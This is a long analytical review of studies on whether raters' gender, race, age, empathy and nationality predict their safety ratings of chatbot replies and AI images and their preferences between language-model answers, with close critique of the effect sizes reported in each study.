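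Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, expected women and men to label texts differently and tested this on several benchmarks, from fairly subjective ones, such as emotion in text, to ones that researchers usually treat as objective. They found no relevant association, according to Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Demographics*. This agrees with the politeness ratings, where gender explained almost nothing, but not with the toxicity ratings of tweets, where gender mattered more than race or political leaning. The effect of gender seems to depend on what people are rating.

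### When a text concerns the rater's own group

A rater's identity seems to matter most when the text is about people like the rater. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues formed three pools of US raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who identified as neither. All three pools rated the same comments, many of which mentioned these groups. Their ratings of identity-related toxicity differed significantly, and the comments with the most disagreement showed nuanced differences in what each pool considered toxic.

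Orlikowski and colleagues cite this work to support their view that demographic effects are strongest when the content concerns the rater's own attributes, as when LGBTQ raters judge homophobic comments. Homan and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and others, in which raters' demographics correlated with how often they flagged anti-Black posts as offensive, but less with their ratings of merely vulgar posts.

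In one study, 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called the chatbot conversation about a "lynching tree" unsafe. If the two groups were the same size, race would explain about 12% of the variance in their verdicts on this conversation. Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters were more sensitive to it because of the history of racial violence against Black Americans. They chose this striking example to illustrate disagreement, and the two groups had only 48 members in total, so the 12% figure is an example of how large the effect can be for a single item, not an estimate of its typical size.

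The same conversation also reversed the overall age pattern. Across all the conversations, younger raters were more likely than older ones to call a reply unsafe, but in this one, 67% of raters from Generation X or older did so, compared with 55% of those from Generation Z. Perhaps older raters were more likely to recognize what the words referred to.

A dataset's overall R² therefore depends partly on how many of its texts concern a particular group. Researchers who fill a dataset with slurs and stereotypes will probably find larger differences between groups than researchers who sample everyday conversations, even with the same raters.

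### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

The conversations that Homan and colleagues analyzed come from DICES, short for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built the dataset (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) because most safety datasets have only three to five raters per conversation, too few to compare groups. They used conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 or 24 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of safety policy.

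DICES has two parts. One contains 990 conversations, each rated by 60 to 70 people from the United States and India. The other contains 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 Americans. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of Americans in each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups, and later removed 19 people for careless work.

A conversation counted as unsafe for a rater who answered "yes" to any of the 16 questions, so individual strictness was important. Even so, ordinary raters were more lenient than the company's own safety experts. In the smaller part of DICES, experts labeled 30% of the conversations unsafe although most raters called them safe. The reverse happened in 4%.

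Homan and colleagues fitted Bayesian multilevel models to both parts. Each estimated effect comes with a credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model is right. In the model without combinations of attributes, South Asian raters' odds of giving a more severe rating were about 3.1 times those of White raters (interval 2.2 to 4.4). East Asian raters' odds were about half those of White raters (0.53, interval 0.36 to 0.77).

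Homan and colleagues state that ratings did not clearly vary by race alone. This seems to conflict with the estimates above, but it comes from a different model, which includes combinations of race with other attributes. In that model, the estimate for race alone compares only raters in the reference categories, who were college-educated men in the first phase of data collection. Among these men, the differences between South Asian, East Asian and White raters were small and uncertain.

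Nationality may also explain some of the gap for South Asian raters. The models did not include the country where a rater lived, and many of the South Asian raters presumably lived in India, while the White raters were mostly American.

These group differences explained little of the variation between individual raters. In a model with no demographic information, a rater one standard deviation stricter than average had about 2.3 times the average rater's odds of giving a more severe rating. This ratio was 2.5 in a model that included race, gender, age, education and phase, and 2.2 when combinations of attributes were added. All three credible intervals overlap. Raters who shared all the recorded attributes therefore seem to have differed in strictness about as much as raters in general, though the comparison is rough because 44 raters did not report their race and the models that use race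 probably exclude them.

### What combinations of attributes add

The effect of gender may differ between ethnic groups, and studying each attribute separately would miss this. Researchers call such effects intersectional. The clearest case in DICES is East Asian women. Homan and colleagues estimate that their odds of giving a more severe rating were 0.47 times what the separate effects of being East Asian and being a woman would imply (interval 0.23 to 0.93). Among White and South Asian raters, by contrast, women reported more safety risks than men.

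The evidence for other combinations is weaker. Homan and colleagues describe a strong effect for South Asian women, but the estimate is 1.56 with an interval from 0.87 to 2.83, which is consistent with no effect. For Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education, they report that the odds of an unsafe rating were 3.1 times higher, with an interval from 0.79 to 15.7. The whole study had only ten Indigenous raters, so this estimate may be unreliable.

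The same caution applies to another finding about Indigenous raters. Their chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for conversations experts considered benign to 53% for those experts considered extreme. Among White raters, the two figures differed by only 11 percentage points. If this pattern holds in a larger sample, it would be a group-by-item interaction of the kind that Hu and Collier's regression cannot detect.

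Once the overall model included raters' race, gender, age and education, adding combinations of these attributes hardly improved it. The marginal R² rose from 0.281 to 0.297, and the conditional R² stayed at 0.604. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that the two models had roughly the same predictive power, but they value the combinations for showing how attributes work together, which is useful for deciding whom to recruit as raters.

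### Harm in AI-generated images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, designed the DIVE dataset to study combinations of demographic attributes. It contains 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts that produced them. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people for 30 groups, covering every combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. After removing people who failed attention checks, they had 637 raters, about 21 per group. Each rater saw about 50 images and scored, on a five-point scale, how harmful each image was to them personally and how harmful others would find it.

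Rastogi and colleagues compared groups by the chance that a member of one would give a higher score than a member of the other, after controlling for other attributes and the topic of the image. A chance of 50% means no difference.

| Comparison | "How harmful do you find this?" | "How harmful would others find this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Woman scores higher than man | 55% | 52% |
| Black rater scores higher than White rater | 57% | 53% |
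| Generation Z rater scores higher than Generation X rater | 50.3% | 50.2% |

All of these differences, including those for age, are statistically significant because the dataset has about 32,000 responses. If the scores followed a bell curve and the groups were equal in size, a chance of 57% would correspond to an R² of about 1.5%, and 55% to about 0.8%. Rastogi and colleagues found the largest difference between ethnic groups when comparing Black and White raters.

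Demographic gaps in ratings shrink when people judge how others would react, so some of the difference seems to come from personal reactions rather than beliefs about what is generally harmful. A developer can therefore make these gaps look larger or smaller by rewording the question.

Rastogi and colleagues chose images that earlier annotators had disagreed about, which limits how far the results apply. People of all backgrounds would probably agree more about a random sample of generated images, most of which are harmless.

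To test combinations of age and ethnicity, they divided the agreement within each group by the agreement between its members and outsiders. A ratio above 1 means members agree more with their own group. The ratio was 1.04 for Generation Z and 1.12 for Black raters, but 1.39 for Black raters in Generation Z and 1.30 for Black Millennials. For Black raters in Generation X, it was only 1.06. Looking at age or ethnicity separately would have missed how much young Black raters agreed with one another.

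The ratio can make agreement within a group seem stronger than it is. Agreement among all DIVE raters was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If young Black raters agreed with outsiders at that level, a ratio of 1.39 would put their agreement with one another at 0.33, so they would still disagree a great deal. Of the 31 pairs of attributes that Rastogi and colleagues tested, only the two with young Black raters remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and no combination of age and gender stood out.

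The demographic combinations that stood out were East Asian women in DICES and younger Black raters in DIVE. The measures also differed, since Homan and colleagues studied how severe the ratings were and Rastogi and colleagues studied how similar they were. It is hard to say from these two datasets which combinations would matter in a third.

Rastogi and colleagues describe demographics as a "crucial proxy" for different viewpoints. Their best evidence comes from a simulation of how companies usually evaluate safety. They repeatedly drew five ratings of each image from one demographic group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and counted the images that the group would probably flag as unsafe and the others would probably pass. For Black, South Asian and Latino raters, the simulation found 24 to 28 such images per group, or about 6% of the 450 images that involved bias or stereotypes.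 For women compared with men, it found 9 to 14 such images of each type (biased, violent and sexually explicit).

Professional raters trained in safety policy also missed many of the images about bias that the DIVE raters found harmful. Rastogi and colleagues don't know the professionals' demographics, so they cannot tell whether training or background explains this. But the simulation suggests that a company with an all-White panel would miss some images that other people find harmful. A more varied panel could reduce that risk, even though knowing that a particular rater is Black or South Asian would do little to predict that person's scores.

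## Age, gender, ethnicity and the choice between chatbot replies

Most people who use an AI assistant are not trying to provoke it, and nearly everyone would call most of its replies safe. Users care more about which reply they like better. A group's general strictness applies equally to both replies, so it doesn't affect which one the group prefers. A demographic label can therefore help predict the choice only if groups like different replies.

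### The PRISM conversations

When Kirk and colleagues collected the PRISM data in late 2023, most datasets of human feedback recorded little about the people who gave it. The team recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online research. They matched samples from the US and the UK to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and sought similar numbers of people from each region of the world. Even so, participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated.

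After a survey about themselves, 1,396 of the participants went on to chat with 21 language models, producing 8,011 conversations. Kirk and colleagues asked each person for six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were to concern something that mattered to the participant or reflected their values, and two were to concern something that people in their community disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation alone, so comparisons between models rest on the opening answers. (Some participants later returned for the follow-up study PRISM-X.)

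Kirk and colleagues found only very minor differences between groups' average scores, so no group seems to have scored much more generously than another. They considered adjusting for each person's scoring habits, but a participant who scores everything low may belong to a community that all the models serve badly, and the adjustment would hide this. The models ranked the same with raw and adjusted scores.

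### People who ask about different things

Participants chose their own topics, which makes the conversations realistic but makes groups harder to compare. Kirk and colleagues used software to sort the opening messages into 22 topics, such as abortion, job searches and travel, leaving about 30% unsorted. For each topic, they then fitted a regression that used the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth, along with the type of conversation, to predict whether a message belonged to that topic.

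Eleven percent of the coefficients for these personal attributes were statistically significant at the 99% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people brought up gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people, and Black participants asked less about climate change than White participants. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

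People with different backgrounds often asked the same things. Kirk and colleagues grouped messages that were nearly identical in meaning and found that 84% of the groups were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw of participants. For example, fourteen people asked some version of "Does God exist?", and half of them were religious.

Age groups can appear to prefer different models only because they ask about different topics. Suppose that people of all ages prefer model A to model B in 70% of conversations about travel and 40% of those about careers. If older people ask about travel 60% of the time and younger people 40% of the time, with the rest of their questions about careers, A will win 58% of older people's conversations and 52% of younger people's. A researcher who looked only at these totals would see an age gap of six percentage points, even though older and younger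 people have the same preferences on each topic. A developer who responded by giving older users model A would serve them worse when they asked about careers.

In PRISM, Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversies but not in those where participants could discuss anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. To reduce the effect of conversation type on the model rankings, Kirk and colleagues used only 1,246 participants who had equal numbers of each type. This helps, but topics still vary within a type. Americans, for example, were more likely than other participants to discuss abortion in their controversial conversations.

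Kirk and colleagues also compared men's and women's average scores for the same model on the same topic. This is the right comparison to test whether gender matters once the topic is fixed, but many combinations of gender, model and topic included only a few people, and they advise caution in reading the results.

### Disagreement about the same reply

Comparing different people's scores for the same answer is a stricter test of personal taste. In PRISM, two or more people sometimes happened to type the same message and receive the same answer. Kirk and colleagues found 40 such cases, in which the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. Three people who asked whether God exists received the one-word answer "yes" and scored it 71, 17 and 17.

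In 44 other cases, one participant scored two or three identical answers, usually because two versions of the same model had replied to one message. The scores for identical answers differed by 6 points on average, and by no more than 1 point in half of the cases. Disagreement between people was therefore much larger than the imprecision of the slider.

However, these participants mostly saw the identical answers at the same time, so the 6 points are weak evidence of how consistent people are from one day to the next. PRISM participants who rated the same exchange on separate occasions sometimes gave very different scores. Many of the 40 cases were also simple greetings. Eight people received "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and gave it scores from 21 to 100. They are unlikely to have disagreed that strongly about a greeting, so some of the spread probably comes from how they used the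 scale.

Forty cases, most with only two raters, are too few to show whether people of the same age or gender agreed more with each other. Kirk and colleagues regressed scores on features of the text, not on participants' demographics. A refusal lowered a reply's score by about 9 points and a numbered or bulleted list raised it by about 7. Together, seven features, including the reply's length, explained only 5.6% of the variance in scores.

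### Rankings that depend on who votes

Kirk and colleagues also asked whether different people would rank the 21 models differently. They counted how often each model beat each of the others and combined the results using a method similar to Google's original one for ranking web pages. The method starts with any model as the current winner and repeatedly picks a random challenger, which replaces the winner with a probability equal to its win rate against that model. A model's final score is the share of time it spends as the winner.

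Some rankings changed considerably between groups. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and one of the Llama models ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. But rankings also changed when the researchers drew 100 participants at random, regardless of background. In these samples, almost any of the top ten models could rank first. With 100 participants, each pair of models was compared only about 14 times, and a fair coin tossed 14 times lands on heads nine or more times about a fifth of the time. A change of several places in a small group is therefore weak evidence that the group's preferences differ from those of participants overall.

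In another analysis, Kirk and colleagues simulated letting only some people choose a model for everyone. They drew 100 people from the US sample, found the model those people rated highest, and checked how well the rest of the sample liked it. They repeated this with 100 men, 100 White people and 100 people aged 45 or over. Models chosen only by men tended to be less popular with the whole US sample than models chosen by a representative group. Models chosen only by White participants were slightly more popular with the whole sample, but less popular with non-White participants. Groups of 10 or 20 people were more likely to choose a poor model, regardless of who was in them.

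These results support recruiting a large and varied group of raters. They are less informative about taste. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation cannot be used to determine whether men and women like different replies or have different conversations. They also warn that the US and UK samples are too small to be representative on traits the study did not measure.

Americans gave the most popular model the highest score in 45% of the conversations where they saw it alongside three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Some of the remaining 55% reflects differences between conversations rather than between people, since one person may prefer one model's answer about cooking and another's about immigration.

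### Age differences in HUMAINE

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) addresses the problem of small groups with a much larger study, HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in the US and the UK compared 28 models. Participants picked a topic and chatted with two unnamed models side by side for at least three turns, with each message going to both models. They then said which model was better overall, or called it a tie, and did the same for four narrower qualities, such as communication style.

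The study recruited people by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, but it did not examine gender. Petrova and colleagues analyzed the choices with an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows for ties. For a comparison between models A and B, it first calculates A's advantage, η:

η = (skill of A − skill of B) + (1/√3) × (group adjustment of A − group adjustment of B)

The group adjustment is the sum of three numbers, one each for the rater's age group, ethnic group and political group. It is positive if people like the rater tend to favor the model more than others do. The advantage then sets the probabilities of the three outcomes:

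P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + ν + e^−η)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + ν + e^−η)

P(B wins) = e^−η / (e^η + ν + e^−η)

The number ν reflects how readily people declare a tie. The formula estimates adjustments for all three kinds of group at once, so it can distinguish, for example, a preference common among young people from one common among Democrats, even if many of the young participants are Democrats. It also pulls adjustments toward zero when the evidence for a difference is weak, so a few unusual votes have little effect.

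Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement by how far a model's rank in each group was from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium showed one of the clearest age patterns. Among people aged 18 to 34, it came first in the US and second in the UK, but among those 55 or older it came fifth and tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher among older people and came first in the older groups in both countries.

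People aged 55 or older also declared more ties on the overall question (12.5%) than people aged 18 to 34 (9.7%). Petrova and colleagues describe this as a 29% rise in indecisiveness, but the difference is only 2.8 percentage points. A tendency to declare ties also does not indicate which model a person will prefer. The wording of the question affected the share of ties far more than age did, with ties in 65% of the judgments about trust, ethics and safety.

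The age pattern could still arise partly because older and younger people asked about different topics. Both models in a comparison answered the same messages, but the formula has no term for topic. The most common subjects were health, sports, technology and cooking. If older people asked more about health, a model that gives good health advice would rank higher with them even if younger people valued that advice equally. Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), the company's own article about the project, lists the relation between topics and demographics as a question for future work.

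All three researchers work for Prolific, which also supplied the participants. In *End-to-end evaluation and training data. Managed for you*, Prolific invites customers to choose evaluators by demographics, among other criteria, so it benefits commercially if people believe that demographics matter. The company has released the data, so others can check the analysis. It also plays down the practical effect in its article, writing that the group differences "were not large enough to fundamentally alter the top-level rankings."

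### What a change in rank means for one person

A rank does not show how far apart two models are. If several models are almost equally good, a slight change in taste could produce a shift of 2.8 places. Petrova and colleagues report a clear order at the top of their leaderboard but could not statistically distinguish many of the lower models.

Suppose models A and B are equally popular overall, each winning 45% of their comparisons and tying in the other 10%. If a group's taste raises A's advantage η by 0.1, A's log odds of winning rather than losing rise by 0.2. In that group, A wins about 49.5% of the comparisons and loses 40.5%. Leaving ties aside, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55%. If young people favored A by this much and older people favored B by the same amount, guessing a person's choice from their age would be right only 55% of the time, and age would explain 1% of the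 variance in choices.

The size of the real shifts depends on τ, which Petrova and colleagues use to set the typical size of the group adjustments. Before seeing the data, they assumed that τ would average about 0.08. At that value, a typical age adjustment would change an even match from 50% to about 53%. The fitted values may be very different, but the paper does not report them.

The rank shifts allow a rough estimate if we assume that the 28 models are evenly spaced in log-odds from best to worst. The table shows how an even match between two models would change if a group ranked one of them a given number of places higher, ignoring ties.

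| How often the best model beats the worst | 1.3 places (average for ethnicity) | 2.8 places (average for age) | 8 places (Magistral in the UK, oldest to youngest group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 52% | 54% | 63% |
| 95% | 54% | 58% | 71% |

Real models are not evenly spaced, so these figures are only a guide. On this estimate, the average age shift would barely help predict one person's choice. Magistral's shift in the UK would help more. If older people were evenly split between Magistral and another model, 63% to 71% of young people would choose Magistral, and age would explain 1.6% to 4.4% of the variance in those choices. But Petrova and colleagues picked Magistral as an example because its ranks differed so much.

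Chance may also explain a good deal of the smaller average shifts, which were 1.3 places for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. If the six combinations of age group and country were about equal in size, each model took part in nearly 300 comparisons in each combination. A win rate based on that many comparisons is typically off by about 3 percentage points, enough to move a model about two places in the 85% row of the table. The formula pulls weakly supported adjustments toward zero, which reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. The larger shift for age is less likely to be due to chance.

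These calculations may understate how well age predicts some choices, because a model's win rate averages over many topics and replies. Younger people might strongly prefer casual replies when they ask personal questions but have no such preference when they ask about a medicine. Prolific also paired models of similar strength to learn as much as possible from each comparison. Two good models often give similar answers, so personal taste affects the choice less than it would if the replies had been written to differ.

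HUMAINE cannot show how much lasting preferences differ among people in the same group. It collected 119,890 judgments, with five questions per comparison. That works out to about one comparison per participant, which is too few to separate lasting preferences from noise.

Petrova and colleagues used the share of ties to check whether combinations of attributes matter. In the US, the effects of age and politics mostly added up, and their interaction accounted for 7% of the variation in tie rates between groups. In the UK, the interaction between politics and ethnicity accounted for 50%. Both figures are shares of the variation between group averages, which is itself only a small part of the variation between people. Some of the UK groups were also tiny. Only 26 observations came from Black supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, and a tie rate of 10% based on 26 observations has a standard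 error of about 6 percentage points.

The ranks can help a company that is choosing one model for all its users. A service for retired people in the UK would have a reason to avoid Magistral that a service for students would not. People over 55 who take paid online studies are probably more comfortable with technology than most people their age, so the age gap in the general population could be larger than the one in HUMAINE.

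### Advice on personal dilemmas

Group differences seem likely in preferences for advice about personal problems, since some people want comfort and others want a plan. In *Your Mileage May Vary*, Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) studied more than 1,300 comparisons by about 200 people, who chose between replies from nine models to 100 emotional dilemmas, such as a relative asking for money when the person is also short of it. The researchers supplied the dilemmas, so differences in what people like to ask about could not distort the results.

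Participants also completed a questionnaire that measures cognitive empathy, the ability to understand how others feel, and affective empathy, the tendency to share their feelings. Both are personal traits, not demographic attributes.

The models' ranks varied widely between groups. Llama 3 70B came fifth overall but first or second among people with high empathy. Its replies often acknowledged the person's feelings for nearly half their length before giving advice. Qwen1.5 110B, which moved quickly to suggestions such as what to say to a housemate, came first or second among people with low empathy. Women ranked the Llama model higher and the Qwen model lower than men did. The Qwen model's rank differed by up to seven places between British and American participants.

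Wang and colleagues conclude that there are significant demographic divides, but they report no effect sizes or statistical tests for the differences in preferences, only tests of the empathy scores. Several of the groups were very small. Only 26 participants were American, and if they made their share of the comparisons, they judged each model about 20 times. A win rate based on 20 comparisons has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so chance could easily move a model by several places in that group's ranking.

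Wang and colleagues suggest that empathy helps explain the national difference, saying that the British participants, who preferred the Llama model, were more empathetic than the Americans. But their own table and test show that the Americans scored higher on empathy.

The figures for gender and empathy are more reliable. On a scale from 1 to 5, women averaged 3.00 for cognitive empathy and men averaged 2.87. For affective empathy, women averaged 3.18 and men 2.97. These differences are about 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, so if the groups were equal in size, gender would explain roughly 2% of the variance in cognitive empathy and 4% in affective empathy.

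Gender would therefore be a poor substitute for asking about empathy directly. Suppose affective empathy explained 10% of the variance in people's choices between a comforting reply and a practical one. If gender influenced those choices only through empathy, it would explain about 0.4% of the variance.

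## Nationality and culture

Many people expect nationality to predict preferences better than age or gender, because a country's schools, laws and media reach almost everyone who grows up there. Social scientists spent decades measuring how closely people's values correlate with nationality before anyone did the same for preferences over AI replies.

### How much values differ between countries

Much of this research uses a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, or one like it. It covers four values: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, discomfort with uncertainty, and what Hofstede called masculinity, a preference for competition and success over care and quality of life. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that measured these values and found that about 80% of the variation was within countries rather than between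 them.

Even 20% probably overstates how well a country label predicts one person's values. Each data point in the analysis is the average of a sample, such as a group of students or managers, which removes most of the differences between individuals. Estimates based on individual answers are lower. Taras and colleagues cite Hofstede's calculation that country explained 4.2% of the variance in survey answers, and a later reanalysis of the same data by Gerhart and Fang that put the figure at 1% to 7%.

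Country averages can differ reliably even when country is a weak predictor of individual answers, because personal differences largely cancel out in an average. If country explains 4.2% of the variance in answers to a question, and a survey asks 1,000 people in each country, about 98% of the variation between the averages reflects real differences between countries, and the rest is sampling error. The answers of two people from the same country would correlate at only about 0.04.

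Some values vary more by country than others. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) compared three large datasets: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and representative samples from 62 countries in the World Values Survey. It found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to autonomy, competence and close relationships. Only conformity seemed to be shared within cultures but not across them.

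Surveys could miss cultural differences if people judge themselves against their neighbors. Someone who is fairly obedient by world standards might feel rebellious in a very strict country and rate themselves that way. Fischer and Schwartz tested whether this or national habits in using rating scales explained their results, and ruled out both.

Religion is another likely exception. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found two dimensions in World Values Survey answers that capture much of the difference between countries. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the underlying questions include how important God is in a person's life, whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable, and how proud people are of their nation. Churches, schools and governments often take positions on these matters, which may be why people in the same country give more similar answers.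 There is less reason to expect countries to differ in how much their people want to be good at what they do.

### Choices between replies in five countries

To find out whether these differences affect what people want from an AI assistant, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov matched each sample to the national population by age, gender, education and region. Participants saw 20 everyday requests from a pool of 60, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked the best of four replies to each. Professional translators put the requests and replies into the local languages.

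One of the four replies was Llama 3.3 70B's default response. The researchers selected the other three to express different values. For 70% of the requests, these three replies differed along one of Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions, with one reply at each end and one balanced. One dimension runs from traditional values (religion, family and respect for authority) to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress individual freedom and tolerance.

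Zhang and colleagues scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 according to where the chosen reply stood on the values being measured, then averaged each person's scores. In all five countries, most people scored near the middle, but many leaned clearly toward each combination of values. The five distributions looked very similar. People varied widely within each country, but the dimensions that separate countries in the World Values Survey did not explain differences between countries here. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is because the requests were ordinary, such as writing a headline for a blog post about Miami, and a person's religious views have little bearing on such requests.

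Some of the variation within countries is probably noise. The main analysis excludes every case in which a participant picked the default reply, which Americans did 61% of the time. If the requests were split evenly between the two dimensions, an American's score on each dimension is based on fewer than three choices on average. Someone who picked at random among the three remaining replies three times would get a score other than the exact middle about three quarters of the time. The survey therefore shows that people from the same country choose differently, but not how much of the difference reflects stable preferences.

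The similarity between countries is less vulnerable to noise, since averages over 3,000 people are precise. But leaving out the default reply removes the choice on which the countries differed most clearly:

| Country | How often participants picked the default reply |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

Across all five countries, nationality explains about 3% of the variance in whether someone picked the default. Between the United States and India alone, it explains about 7%.

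The reason for the gap is unclear. The default reply usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, which Indian participants may have liked less. Translation may also have mattered, because half of the Indian participants read the replies in Hindi. Careless answers would push the figure toward 25%, the rate for random picks among four replies. However, if attentive Indian participants chose the default as often as Americans did, about 72% of the Indian answers would have to be random to produce the observed rate, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

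### When the replies are too alike

Countries and individuals can't show different preferences if the replies they choose between are nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues gave the survey's requests to 21 language models and used another model to judge which values the answers expressed. In English, almost all the answers leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of the human scores.

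Developers usually produce candidate replies by sampling several times from one or more models. When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies this way, 15% of sets contained at least one traditional reply and 30% contained at least one survival-oriented reply, averaged across models. When they instead asked a model to write all four replies together and "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

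The researchers also tested whether a model could learn a preference from data such as PRISM, whose replies were sampled independently from 21 models. They had an AI judge relabel the PRISM comparisons, always favoring the more traditional reply, and trained a small Llama model on the result. The trained model's answers were more traditional than the original model's in 56% of comparisons, barely above the 50% expected from no change. When the replies came from negatively correlated sampling, the figure was 81%. Even a perfectly consistent preference was therefore hard to learn from the original PRISM replies.

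This is a reason for caution about weak group differences in PRISM, since people cannot show a preference for traditional replies if none of the replies is traditional. But similar replies also hide differences between people in the same group. More varied replies would probably reveal more disagreement both between and within groups, so the share of disagreement that nationality explains could go up or down.

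The Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues built with the new method, is better suited to finding out. It holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median participant made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about identical replies.

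The participants are not typical of their countries, however, because they had to read instructions and explain their choices in English. Brazilians and Indians who know English are probably closer to Americans in outlook than those who don't, which would make the countries look more alike than they are.

### Recognizing a country from its people's values

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) criticizes PRISM as too Western because over 65% of its participants are White and more than 40% come from the United States or the United Kingdom. The paper also objects that PRISM and Community Alignment record preferences between generic replies, which leaves the values behind those preferences unclear. It starts instead from the Integrated Values Survey, which interviewed 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories.

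The researchers drew 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. They kept questions about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing, and dropped questions about facts and personal practices, such as how often someone attends religious services. Language models then turned each person's answers into imagined requests for advice, each with one reply the person would presumably like and one they would not. For example, someone who ranked family above work might become a user deciding whether to accept a promotion in a distant city. This produced about 500,000 synthetic comparisons, but the respondents never saw the replies.

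One check by Agarwal and colleagues seems to contradict the finding that country explains little. They trained a simple statistical model to predict whether each of 500 respondents came from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe, using all of their survey answers. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guesses. Using only the synthetic comparisons, it was right 78% of the time.

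Both findings can be true because many weak clues add up. Suppose people from two countries answer 41 unrelated questions, and the national averages differ by half a standard deviation on each. Country then explains only about 6% of the variance in any one answer. Someone who knew a person's country could correctly guess whether that person's answer to one question was above or below the overall average 60% of the time. But someone who saw all 41 answers could name the person's country about 95% of the time. Real answers are correlated, so the clues add up more slowly, but they still add up. A developer who knows a user's country and has to predict the user's answers has the harder task.

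Agarwal and colleagues also trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of the five countries. They tested these versions on 900 dilemmas, such as whether to give everyone the same bonus or reward the best performers. An AI judge scored the answers on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers compared the average scores with national averages from GLOBE, a survey of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. Training reduced the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the original model the user's country reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%, but these reductions were not statistically significant.

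In another test, people in India, Brazil and Japan compared answers from the trained and original models. They favored the trained model 66% of the time, although the result for Brazil alone (58%) was not statistically significant. The researchers had picked dilemmas on which the two models differed most, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary requests.

Participants in both tests had to say which answer was more typical of values commonly held in their country, not which they preferred, so neither test measures what individuals want. A young woman in Mumbai could correctly identify advice to obey her parents as typically Indian and still find it useless. Agarwal and colleagues chose this question because their small samples did not represent the countries and they wanted to measure national tendencies.

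The models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles, so the Indian and Japanese versions resembled each other much more than the two national averages do. A simpler training method kept 30%, which suggests that some of the loss comes from the training rather than the data.

### Training a reward model for one country

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing individual preferences. The researchers used the PRISM data to train reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom, which they treated as representing majority opinion. They set aside 15% of the participants in each country and tested how often the reward model picked the reply that these people had scored higher.

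The method starts with a shared reward model already trained on broad preference data. For each comparison, it uses the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the probability that the shared model assigns to the reply the person chose. If this probability is above a threshold, the method discards the comparison, since the shared model already predicts the choice. The remaining comparisons should show what is distinctive about the country's preferences.

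Oh and colleagues worry that the most surprising choices are often mistakes or extreme opinions. They therefore give each comparison a weight, W, during training:

W = min(1, e^((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β))

Here r is the shared model's score, and β controls how steeply the weight falls. If the shared model scores the person's chosen reply higher, the weight is 1. If it scores the rejected reply 1.4 points higher and β is 1, the weight is 0.25. This second case occurred with a Canadian who asked whether Nietzsche was wrong and preferred a reply that gave no judgment.

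The researchers tested the method on two shared models, Tülu 3 and an older, smaller model from the OpenAssistant project. The table shows the average accuracy across the seven countries. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Starting from OpenAssistant | Starting from Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model with no further training | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Trained on all of the country's comparisons | 62.1% | 62.9% |
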